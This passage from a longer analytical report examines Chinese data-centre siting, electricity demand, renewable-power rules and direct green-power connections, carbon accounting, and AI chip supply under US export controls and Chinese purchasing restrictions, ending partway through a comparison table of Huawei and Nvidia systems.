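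Qu and colleagues studied how much the world would gain by moving computing to places with spare energy. They estimated building costs in more than 4,000 regions, taking account of power, water, fibre and land. They then used an hourly model of power systems to find the cheapest sites for 2030 under 36 combinations of data-centre growth and climate policy. The model excluded tasks that must stay local, about 5% of the total, and required most other services to respond within 100 ms.

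If companies kept building around existing centres, 10–15% of the world's data-centre capacity would still lack a grid connection in 2030. Moving the work elsewhere would bring more than 95% of that capacity into use and cut its construction costs by 44–47%. Halving the permitted network delay from 100 ms to 50 ms increased the share left unconnected by only about 3%, which supports the view that distance is a minor obstacle for most computing work.

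Most of the benefit goes to America and Europe, where grid connections are slow. China appears mainly as a host that can supply about 90% of incoming capacity from its public grid, because it has built so many power plants and lines. In practice little of that work would move to China because of concerns about data security and energy security, which Qu and colleagues left out.

A Chinese developer is unlikely to save 45% by moving west. The model compares moving with building a private power plant in a congested area, and the move cuts the cost from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt of computing equipment. Zakaria estimates that construction in China costs about $7 on the same basis, already less than the model's best result. Neither figure includes servers or accelerators, the largest expense. The model also sets no limit on how much data the fibre network can carry, and bandwidth is a known weakness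 of China's east–west links.

### What the host regions gain

Residents of Gui'an told visiting AFP reporters in July 2026 that data centres had brought better roads, more trade and jobs close to home. One vendor credited the centres with two new universities. These accounts, which The Straits Times published, are probably sincere, but according to the same article, China tightly controls dissent over central government policy.

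Data centres create few permanent jobs for the money invested. The 100-megawatt site in the cost example costs about 12.7 billion yuan to build and equip with Huawei chips, and spends 20 million yuan a year on staff. Assuming each worker costs 150,000 yuan a year, that pays for about 130 people. Construction employs many more, but only for a year or two.

Subsidies can exceed those wages. At Horinger's price, the site's electricity would cost about 336 million yuan a year. Some local governments now pay up to half the electricity bill for users of Chinese chips. Paying half of this site's bill would cost more than eight times its payroll, and the local government would need substantial taxes or new industries to recover the money.

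Evidence that data centres attract new industries is mixed. Zhongwei had attracted more than 200 cloud and supporting companies by 2023, according to the Tsinghua researchers, who did not report how many people these companies employed. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University told AFP that immediate benefits had been "elusive" both in China and elsewhere. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告(2025年)* (2025) finds that computing has significant spillover effects on national economic growth. But if a factory in Jiangsu becomes more productive by using servers in Guizhou, most of the gain stays in Jiangsu.

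Guizhou's record fits that worry. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to the Taiwanese research institute DSET. This is weak evidence that data centres failed, because they are only one influence on wages in a province of nearly 40 million people. Guizhou's debt is a more immediate concern. In 2024 only one province had a heavier debt burden relative to its revenue, so Guizhou can hardly afford data centres that mainly benefit other provinces.

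## Supplying a data centre with wind and solar power

China's western provinces often generate more wind and solar power than they can use or send elsewhere. Caixin's *As Renewable Power Goes Unused, China to Expand Direct Plant-User Model* (2026) attributes widespread waste of renewable power to capacity growing faster than the grid's ability to absorb it. Data centres could use some of this surplus, but they also need electricity on calm nights, when wind and solar plants produce almost nothing.

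### How much electricity data centres use

Chinese data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025 according to 安 and 王, or 196 billion according to Lai and Huang (2026) in *数据中心建设强化“算电协同”*. Wang Xiaoming (2026), in *“算电协同”勾勒出数字与能源融合新图景*, puts the lower figure at 1.6% of national electricity use, while Lai and Huang put theirs at 1.9%. Both pairs imply nearly the same national total, so the sources disagree about what counts as a data centre.

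| Period | Billion kWh | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 150 | CAICT, 8.1 million standard racks in use |
| 2024 | 166 | CAICT, data centres |
| 2025 | 170 | 安 and 王, "computing facilities" |
| 2025 | 196 | Lai and Huang, data centres |
| January–June 2026 | 49 | Wang Xiaoming, "internet data services" |
| 2030 | Over 700 | Forecast in Lai and Huang |
| 2030 | 800 | National Energy Administration forecast |

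None of these sources defines its 2025 figure, but the growth rates suggest that the figures differ in scope. The 196 billion would be 18% above CAICT's figure for 2024, which is quoted in Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). 安 and 王 say that their 170 billion was up about 30%, which implies only 131 billion for 2024, so their count is probably narrower and perhaps leaves out small server rooms. "Internet data services" is narrower still. It appears to be a category of business customers, so it presumably excludes the data centres that banks and factories run for themselves.

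AI chips probably account for a small part of the total. China officially had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. At full load, these would use about 22 billion kWh a year if they needed as much power per operation as the H100 cluster described earlier, and about 39 billion kWh if they needed as much as Huawei's systems.

The National Energy Administration's forecast of 800 billion kWh for 2030 comes from Tian and Liu. Reaching it from 170 billion would take growth of 36% a year. The forecast is hard to reconcile with MIIT's target of 9,800 EFLOPS. Even if Huawei's systems provided all of that capacity and ran continuously, they would use only about 240 billion kWh a year, and ordinary servers would have to roughly quadruple their consumption to account for the rest. The energy planners either expect far more AI capacity than MIIT does or have allowed a generous margin.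 Tian and Liu recommend building power plants and lines somewhat ahead of demand, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

### The 80% rule

New data centres in the hub regions are supposed to get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. In March 2025 the NDRC and other bodies said in *关于促进可再生能源绿色电力证书市场高质量发展的意见* (2025) that this share should rise further. Other data centres should reach the national average for renewable electricity use by 2030.

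Officials enforced the rule only lightly at first. Their July notice, *关于2025年可再生能源电力消纳责任权重及有关事项的通知* (2025), set renewable power shares for five industries in each province, including new hub data centres. Officials measured compliance mainly by green certificates, which are tradable records of renewable generation. In 2025 they formally assessed aluminium smelters but only monitored the results for data centres.

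Order No. 42, in force since 1 August 2026, introduced penalties for companies that miss their minimum share. A company first has three months to buy certificates for the shortfall, according to the official explanation translated in GMT8 Press' *National Energy Administration* (2026). If it still falls short, officials summon it for talks, issue a notice about it and add the failure to its credit record. The explanation mentions no fines. *China issues renewables consumption rules set to fuel new growth cycle* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the central government will monitor progress every quarter and evaluate it every year.

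The order leaves each industry's targets and transition periods to annual policies, so a developer has to check the current year's notice to see whether a data centre will be assessed or only monitored. China Policy's *new measures extend renewable consumption targets beyond electricity* (2026) lists new hub data centres among the industries that already have a required renewable share.

### PUE limits and the plans of 2026

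A lower PUE reduces the electricity a site needs. Cutting the PUE of the 100-megawatt example site from 1.2 to 1.1 would save about 88 million kWh a year, or 8% of its consumption.

In October 2026 the financial site 中财网 reported a much stricter limit, a PUE of at most 1.1 for new hub data centres, along with the 80% renewable share. Its article *算电协同升格国家战略 绿电直连引爆新基建估值* (2026) attributes these requirements to new policies, citing brokers' research that refers to two plans, one by four government bodies and one by seven.

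Four bodies, led by the NDRC and the National Energy Administration, issued the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026) in April. Xinhua's summary of the plan mentions 29 tasks and a much better supply of clean energy by 2030, but no PUE limit. The plan calls for coordinated planning of large renewable bases and computing hubs, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026). It also encourages exploring direct supply from nuclear power and hydrogen.

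The seven bodies, led by the internet regulator, followed in September. The passage on data centres quoted in 第一财经's *七部门：探索算力设施800V高压直流供电架构* (2026) supports liquid cooling, direct connections to renewable plants, long-duration storage and refitting old sites. It does not include the 1.1 limit or the 80% share.

The 1.1 limit is therefore unconfirmed, and there is some evidence against it. Chongqing belongs to a hub, yet two months after the four-body plan its government set targets of 1.25 for new data centres in 2026 and 1.2 in 2027. Lai and Huang give a range of 1.2–1.3 for new data centres in the hubs. A limit of 1.1 is technically possible, since the best Chinese sites with liquid cooling reach 1.04, but it would rule out many of the data centres that companies are building now.

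Cities check PUE more directly than renewable shares. Beijing's plan for existing data centres, *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, covers sites that use at least 5 million kWh a year. The city monitors their energy use online and, since 2026, has charged sites with a PUE above 1.35 a higher electricity price. It also pays up to 30 million yuan towards a site's improvements. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission included computing facilities with 800 or more standard racks in its 2026 energy inspections.

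MIIT and four other bodies also keep a national list of green computing facilities. Liu Xin (2026) reports in *2026年度国家绿色算力设施推荐工作启动* that the newest criteria give more weight to renewable power, water use and the share of racks filled. The five bodies can remove a site whose PUE does not meet the requirement. An operator loses some prestige if its site is removed, but a higher electricity price is a stronger incentive.

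### Buying certificates or green power

The easiest way to reach 80% is to buy certificates. Each one represents 1,000 kWh from a renewable plant, and the buyer keeps using ordinary grid electricity. The 100-megawatt site, which uses 1.05 billion kWh a year, would need about 840,000 certificates. At an assumed price of 10 yuan each, they would cost 8.4 million yuan, or 0.4% of the site's yearly cost with Huawei chips. At 50 yuan each, they would still cost less than 2%.

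At prices like these, the 80% rule would hardly affect how much AI capacity companies build or where they build it. It may not affect the electricity supply much either, because companies can buy certificates from a wind farm that was already running in another province, for electricity generated in a different season.

Traded green power links the buyer more closely to a plant. A data centre signs a contract with a wind or solar company and receives the electricity over the public grid, along with the certificates, for the agreed price plus grid charges. According to Wang Xiaoming, the four-body plan encourages new computing facilities to sign multi-year contracts of this kind. A long contract can help a developer borrow money for a new plant.

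In return, the data centre takes on the risk that electricity prices will fall while it still has to pay the contract price, possibly for longer than its servers last. The contract also doesn't add capacity to a congested power line. Provincial governments can be another obstacle, although Order No. 42 now forbids them from restricting renewable electricity trade between provinces.

### A direct line to the plant

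A direct green-power connection supplies a user from a wind or solar plant over a dedicated line, so both sides can physically trace the electricity. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration set the conditions for these connections in May 2025 in document 650, *关于有序推动绿电直连发展有关事项的通知*. A project may be completely separate from the public grid, but a data centre would normally want a grid connection as backup.

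For connected projects, the notice limits how far the plant and the user can be mismatched:

| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Share of the plant's available output that the user consumes | At least 60% a year |
| Share of the user's electricity that comes from the plant | At least 30%, rising to 35% by 2030 |
| Share of output sold to the grid | Usually at most 20% |
| Sales to the grid where the spot market does not run continuously | None |

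A data centre that meets only the 30% minimum has to buy certificates or green power for another 50 percentage points to meet the 80% rule. A project that uses 60% of its output and exports 20% wastes the remaining 20%.

That waste raises the price of the electricity. Suppose a solar plant must earn 0.19 yuan for every kWh it generates, the lowest western price mentioned earlier. If it exports a fifth of its output at that price and wastes another fifth, the data centre has to pay about 0.25 yuan per kWh. If the plant cannot export at all and wastes 40%, the price rises to 0.32 yuan, which is what data centres in Horinger paid for grid electricity in 2023. These prices exclude the dedicated line, any batteries and the grid charges, and the notice forbids local governments from waiving those charges in breach of national rules.

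The user also takes over some of the grid company's responsibilities. It has to declare how much power it may exchange with the grid, stay within that amount and bear the consequences of any interruptions it causes. The plant and the data centre should start operating at the same time, so a delay to a solar farm could leave expensive chips idle.

Direct connection has spread quickly. Twenty-four provincial-level regions issued their own rules for it in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026). The national energy plan for 2026–2030 supports direct connection for data centres, as Che and Baptista (2026) report for Reuters.

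Document 650 covers only one user per project. In May 2026 another notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *Two departments* (2026), allowed several companies to share plants under the same 60% and 30–35% limits. Data centres with different busy hours can together use more of a plant's output than one can alone. Inner Mongolia's rules for shared projects give priority to computing facilities and to producers of green hydrogen, ammonia and methanol.

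Some projects combine generation, storage and the data centre under one control system. According to Wang Xiaoming, the first Chinese data centre of this kind with a direct connection to its wind and solar plants began operating in Ulanqab in July 2025. It uses power from those plants first, stores the surplus and draws on the grid when the generated and stored power run out.

Batteries make such a project more useful but more expensive. The 100-megawatt example site draws 120 megawatts in total, so it would need 1.44 million kWh of storage to run through a 12-hour night without wind. At an assumed 800 yuan per kWh, this would cost about 1.15 billion yuan, or 77 million a year if the batteries last 15 years. A company could afford that, since it is about 3% of the site's yearly cost with Huawei chips. Storage for a calm week would cost fourteen times as much.

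### Zhongwei's solar and wind plants

Zhongwei in Ningxia combines these methods. In May 2026 a 500-megawatt solar farm began supplying data centres there directly. A 1.5-gigawatt wind farm, about 40 kilometres to the south, was due to connect to the grid in September. Xinhua reports that the two farms will be able to meet the cluster's annual demand of 2.29 billion kWh, which includes demand from future data centres.

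Lai and Huang say that the Zhongwei project will generate 4.3 billion kWh a year at full capacity, but they do not list the project's plants. The figure must include the wind farm, because the solar farm alone would have to run at full power for 8,600 of the year's 8,760 hours to produce that much. If the solar farm is assumed to produce the equivalent of 1,700 full-power hours a year, it generates 0.85 billion kWh. The wind farm would then need the equivalent of 2,300 full-power hours to produce the rest, which is plausible for a Chinese wind farm.

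On average, then, the plants would produce nearly twice what the data centres need:

2.29 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 261 megawatts of demand

4.3 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 491 megawatts of supply

Yet supply in any hour can be far above or below demand. In the next table, the solar farm is assumed to run at 80% of capacity at noon, and the wind farm at 60% in a strong wind and 5% in a calm.

| Hour | Solar (MW) | Wind (MW) | Surplus or shortfall against 261 MW |
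|---|---|---|---|
| Windy noon | 400 | 900 | +1,039 |
| Calm noon | 400 | 75 | +214 |
| Windy night | 0 | 900 | +639 |
| Calm night | 0 | 75 | −186 |

At night, the wind farm has to run at at least 17% of its capacity to supply the data centres. A calm night of 12 hours would leave a shortfall of about 2.2 million kWh. Batteries could cover this with solar power stored that day, but only partly if the calm continued. On a calm day with average sunshine, the two plants would generate about 4.1 million kWh, while the data centres would use 6.3 million. After three such days, the total shortfall would exceed a full day's consumption. Building batteries for such a rare event makes little sense when the grid can supply the power.

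The surplus is also why Zhongwei does not get all its electricity through a direct line. If the data centres took all their electricity from the two plants, they would use only 53% of the output, below the 60% minimum in document 650. Wang Xiaoming describes a mixed system in which the solar farm supplies the data centres directly and they buy the wind power under a traded contract. The solar farm could cover at most 37% of the projected demand, so the cluster depends on purchases to reach 80%.

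Those purchases were already large. The brokerage Kaiyuan Securities says renewable power made up more than 65% of the park's electricity in 2025, before the solar farm opened. A China Mobile engineer told Xinhua that the share at one of the company's facilities was now above 80%. The two figures cover different sites, so comparing them does not show how much the direct line added.

Zhongwei's projected electricity demand also seems too low for its official computing capacity. The city's data administration claims 283 EFLOPS, about 13% of MIIT's national total. If these are 16-bit operations, Nvidia H100s would need about 440 megawatts to perform them, and Huawei's systems would need more. The projected average load for the whole cluster, including future data centres, is only 261 megawatts. The city may be counting 8-bit operations, many of the chips may be idle, or the demand figure may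 leave out some of the data centres.

### Moving computing to match the weather

A data centre needs less energy storage if it can delay some of its work until the wind blows. Training an AI model is the easiest large task to delay, because the developer can save the state of the run and resume later. Companies can also postpone processing training data or answering large batches of questions when nobody is waiting for the answers. They can't delay the work of a chatbot or a payment system, which has to respond at once.

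However, delaying work leaves expensive chips idle. In the 100-megawatt example, the Huawei chips and the building cost about 215,000 yuan an hour whether or not the chips are working, and the site uses 120,000 kWh in that hour. Pausing work would therefore save money only if electricity cost more than about 1.8 yuan per kWh, over four times the eastern price of 0.43 yuan. With H200s, the threshold is over 5 yuan. For servers that the owner has already written off, it falls to about 0.3 yuan, so older machines are much better suited to adjusting their work to the supply of wind and solar power.

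Moving work to another data centre avoids pausing it, if chips are free there. The siting evidence suggests that network delay is rarely the problem. For inference, a company can send more requests to a region with spare power. A large training run is harder to move. The saved state of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, like Alibaba's of August 2026, might take up about 34 terabytes, assuming 14 bytes for each parameter. A fully used line of 100 gigabits per second could send it in about 45 minutes. But the developer would also need an equally large idle cluster at the other end, and China has very few of those.

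Tian and Liu suggest adjusting the cooling equipment instead during summer peaks. A site can cool its water or halls in advance, then turn the equipment down for an hour or two. This reduces only a small part of the load, because at a PUE of 1.2 everything besides the computing equipment uses just a sixth of the electricity. Backup batteries could reduce demand on the grid further. Backup diesel generators could too, but they would cause extra pollution.

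In 2024 the National Data Administration started pilots in three hub regions and in Qinghai and Xinjiang to test direct power supply, mixtures of power sources and adjustable computing load, according to 环球网. Public accounts contain little about the results. 安 and 王 report that computing load has helped to balance the grid, and that indicators for coordinating computing with energy rose by 496.8% in a year. Planners cannot use this percentage because 安 and 王 give no figures in megawatts or hours and do not describe the effects on users.

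A better measurement comes from a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, where the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 accelerators by 25% for three hours without unacceptable delays to the work. The result is encouraging for short peaks, but the cluster was much smaller than one of 10,000 chips, and a three-hour reduction would not get a data centre through a windless night. The National Energy Administration's plan for 2026–2028 calls for more use of such flexibility, though the published passage sets no amount.

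Large training clusters can also make the grid less stable. Because the chips in a training run calculate and wait in step, their power use can rise and fall within seconds. If a run crashes, much of the load disappears at once while power plants keep generating, which pushes up the grid's frequency and voltage. In July 2024 a line fault in Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power at almost the same time, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down.

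Tian and Liu want researchers to study these sudden changes in power use more closely in China. The risk is greater on a weak local grid with a lot of solar power. If the 100-megawatt site stopped suddenly at noon, its directly connected solar plant would have to cut output within seconds, charge batteries or send far more power to the grid than the project had declared. Batteries at the site can absorb most swings of a few seconds, and operators can program the chips to change their power use more gradually.

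### How much carbon the plants save

Lai and Huang report that the Zhongwei project will cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3.65 million tonnes a year. With an annual output of 4.3 billion kWh, that is 0.85 kilograms per kWh, roughly what a coal plant emits. The estimate is therefore correct only if every kWh from the new plants replaces coal power. But the data centres will use only about half of the output, and much of their demand is new. Meeting new demand with wind power prevents an increase in emissions, which is worthwhile, but it does not reduce existing emissions. Any reduction has to come from the other two billion kWh, if the grid can use them.

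Annual accounting also hides the hours when a data centre runs on coal. Wind and solar plants generated about a quarter of the electricity that China used in the first half of 2026, according to Wang Xiaoming, and coal still supplies much of the power on calm nights in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. If annual accounts showed the 100-megawatt site using 80% renewable power, its emissions would appear to be about 180,000 tonnes a year at the coal rate. If renewable plants covered only half of its consumption hour by hour, the real figure would be nearer 450,000 tonnes. Hohhot's claim that its data centres use more than 85% renewable power could conceal a similar gap, because the city's party secretary did not say whether the match was annual or hourly.

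It matters just as much whether the renewable plants are additional, meaning that nobody would have built them without the data centre. The case for additionality is strongest where electricity is being wasted. 李's *1360号文与我国新能源消纳政策的系统性升级* reports that wind and solar plants in some western areas had to discard more than 5% of their potential output in 2025. A data centre adds almost no emissions while it runs on power that would otherwise be discarded. Document 650 also lets renewable projects that cannot get a grid connection supply a user directly, and without this option their electricity might never be generated.

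Under the same notice, directly connected plants count towards each province's plan for new wind and solar capacity. A wind farm built for a data centre adds to total capacity if the province raises its plan to match the new demand, but it may replace one that would have supplied homes and factories if the province treats the plan as a ceiling. The claim that a data centre adds renewable capacity is weakest when it buys certificates from plants that were already running and could sell all their power.

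Officials could test data centres' claims about renewable power use much better than they do now. Direct-connection projects already have to install separate meters for generation, the user's own consumption and storage. Comparing those readings hour by hour would show how much renewable power a data centre used, which an annual total of certificates cannot show.

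## Obtaining chips under American export controls and Chinese purchasing rules

Chinese companies find AI accelerators much harder to obtain than electricity or buildings. Even if all of China's official AI capacity at the end of 2025 had come from Huawei's systems, which use a lot of power, it would have used less than 0.4% of the country's electricity, so doubling that capacity would barely strain the national supply. Buildings are also available, since many finished data centres have empty racks.

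Prices are the clearest evidence of a chip shortage. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the eastern electricity price of 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the increase would pay for about 75 years of the server's electricity. Filling the 100-megawatt example site with H200s at the new price would cost about 51 billion yuan, twice the earlier estimate. The price comes from one unnamed source in an unofficial market, but it is consistent with what Tencent and Alibaba have reported. Tencent missed its 2025 spending plan for lack of chips, and Alibaba has warned that it may have to build less.

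China has many idle accelerators, but most are too slow or too scattered to train a large model. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, has compared the rush to add capacity to building highways ahead of the traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*.

### American controls from 2022 to 2025

The American government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips for Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department blocked most of those a year later. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside an accelerator's processor. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer, when Chinese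 officials were already discouraging companies from buying it. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) recounts.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into effect. Officials' default had been to refuse a licence for such chips. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The next table applies these limits to three chips, using their makers' specifications.

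| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed denial |

The TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's score, so officials probably chose the products first and then set the limits to fit them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, remain barred.

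The rule covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States first, where the government collected a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). US officials still presume they should deny a licence when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a site abroad. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one it owned in Singapore.

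To qualify, an exporter must limit the total TPP of each product it ships to China and Macau to 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If American customers had bought two million chips of one model, China and Macau could receive one million. The limit rises with every American sale, so it does little to restrain exports of a popular older chip. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.

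An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country. It checks the chip's speed, memory and the bandwidth of its connections to other chips. The test can detect a chip that is faster than its licence allows, but it cannot detect how the buyer later uses the chip.

Other conditions cover how the chips are used. The buyer must screen its customers and keep military and weapons users from accessing the chips remotely. The exporter must list the intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, which gives American officials a rare view of who uses large clusters in China. Unless the bureau agrees, a cloud provider may not share the weights (parameters) of models trained on the chips with anyone the licence does not name. On a strict reading, this would stop Alibaba from publicly releasing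 the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. The rule would be very difficult to enforce inside China because the American government would depend largely on what the buyer told the exporter.

### What Chinese companies received

In February 2026 an American enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200 chips to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In July Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

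The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing figures in November, and AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) summarises them. The table lists them alongside press reports of what happened next.

| Stage | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters requested, December 2025–May 2026 | Over 3.4 million | House committee |
| American officials approved, same period | 879,000 | House committee |
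| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 | Two unnamed sources |
| Chinese officials might admit in total | Under 200,000 | Press report, July |
| Several large internet companies obtained | About 10,000 each | One unnamed source |

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received 31% of the American approvals, although the Pentagon lists all four as companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military. A unit of the telecom equipment maker ZTE later won approval, as Shepardson and Freifeld report.

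Nvidia's accounts cast doubt on the reported size of the Hong Kong stockpile. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would buy about 43,000 H200s at the server price used in the cost example, or 96,000 at an assumed $25,000 each. If 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong, Nvidia or its distributors must still have owned most of them. Alternatively, the sources may have exaggerated the number.

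Each large company obtained about 10,000 H200s, far too few for a training run the size of Grok 4's. If the stockpile exists, the Chinese government was the obstacle to importing it in 2026, and letting all of it in would raise China's official AI capacity by 27%.

Electricity could also be an obstacle while the chips have to stay outside mainland China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that this rule covers most of each company's allowance, which is thought to be up to 100,000 chips. Hong Kong can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Running 600,000 H200s would take more than a gigawatt, including cooling.

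On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and planned no more deliveries. She gave no reason. The January rule still permits applications, but the main product it covers is no longer on sale to Chinese buyers.

Chinese companies have turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a desktop graphics card that Nvidia can sell them without breaching the export limits. They have ordered more than 10 million, according to *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026). ByteDance and others found in early tests that they could connect large numbers of the cards to train small models. The cards have less memory than data-centre chips, and a cluster of them needs more electricity for the same work.

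Nvidia may never fill most of these orders. It plans to make 6 million cards over the next one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* put the share Nvidia could fill at 10%, or about 300,000 of the 3 million cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* implies about 64,000 cards at the expected price of $11,000 each. Until deliveries are clearer, it would be a mistake to count the orders as capacity.

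### Chinese restrictions on foreign chips

The American rule is in the Federal Register, but Beijing does not appear to have published its main restrictions on foreign chips as national rules, so outsiders know about them from journalists and consultants.

| Reported measure | Who it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of chips must be Chinese | Data centres, from August 2025 | Press reports |
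| No foreign accelerators | State-funded data centres, from November 2025 | Press reports |
| Up to half of the electricity bill paid | Some users of Chinese chips | Reports of local subsidies |
| Case-by-case approval of H200 imports | Companies that buy H200s | Press reports |
| At least 80% domestic technology | The planned national network | Press report of a draft |

Private instructions let officials adjust restrictions as chip supply or relations with Washington change, but it is hard for companies to plan computing clusters when they haven't seen the limits in writing.

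The ban for state-funded centres seems to be the strictest of these measures. Tom's Hardware reported that officials told builders to remove Nvidia, AMD and Intel parts from projects less than 30% complete. That affects telecom operators and local governments more than Alibaba or ByteDance, which pay for most of their own sites. Beijing controls private buyers through import approvals instead. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors first for inference, according to The Information as cited by AsiaOne. This policy makes sense while good training chips are scarce, because inference runs well on weaker ones.

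The electricity subsidies remove one disadvantage of Chinese chips. Huawei's systems use about 1.8 times as much electricity per operation as H200s, so a user who pays half the bill spends about 10% less on electricity than an H200 user does for the same work. At the 100-megawatt Huawei site, though, halving the bill saves 225 million yuan a year, less than 10% of the total yearly cost. The subsidy helps a company that has already chosen Huawei, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips or for software that doesn't work well.

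The 80% requirement's effect on the national network would depend on what officials count. If they counted chips, and the Chinese chips were Ascend 910Bs with a third of an H100's speed, the 20% of chips that were foreign could supply over 40% of the capacity. With Ascend 910Cs, they would supply about a quarter. However, the draft relies heavily on government money, so the reported ban on foreign accelerators in state-funded centres would leave little use for the foreign allowance.

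### Chinese production and the memory shortage

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They would be equivalent to about 270,000 H100s if all were 910Bs, or about 625,000 if all were 910Cs. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from these chips in 2026, but prices are rising so fast that revenue is an unreliable guide to output.

Huawei has raised its quoted price for its next accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, raised its quotes by 20–30%. If the chips in the 100-megawatt Huawei example cost 20% more, the site's yearly cost would rise by 312 million yuan, which is more than the most it could save by moving west for cheaper electricity.

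HBM is one cause of the higher prices. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume, and that Huawei sells chips with own-brand HBM without naming the supplier. Huawei might be using stock from before the American ban, or a factory it prefers not to identify. Its engineers will present a new HBM design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Even if the design works, Huawei would still need a factory that can make it reliably in large numbers.

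Processors are also scarce. SMIC makes China's most advanced AI processors with a process roughly equivalent to 7 nanometres, a generation that TSMC put into mass production in 2018. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC is using over 93% of its capacity for this process, and that every approved Chinese chip designer is competing for the rest. According to 정, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company was limiting sales abroad because it could hardly meet demand at home.

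Yicai reports that Alibaba's Zhenwu V900 accelerator and a supernode, a system that closely connects many of these chips, are due in the first quarter of 2027. The V900 will give Alibaba an alternative to Nvidia and Huawei, but it will also compete with other Chinese chips for factory space. It will add to China's total computing capacity only if it can be made without reducing production of those chips.

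Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers will meet about 76% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030. If that is right, a rule requiring 80% Chinese chips in every data centre would still leave some short of chips that year.

### Huawei's systems compared with Nvidia's

A single Ascend 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, roughly four-fifths of the H200's, and 128 gigabytes of memory against the H200's 141. Its memory bandwidth is about two-thirds as high. The newer 950DT has a TPP of only about 8,000, according to the specifications Huawei announced in September 2025. It partly compensates with faster memory, faster connections between chips and support for shorter number formats, which developers increasingly use.

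Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. In April 2025, the consultancy SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system American companies use.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Speed at 16 bits (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 |
| High-bandwidth memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 |
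| Electrical power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |
| Kilowatts per PFLOPS | 1.9 | 0.8 |

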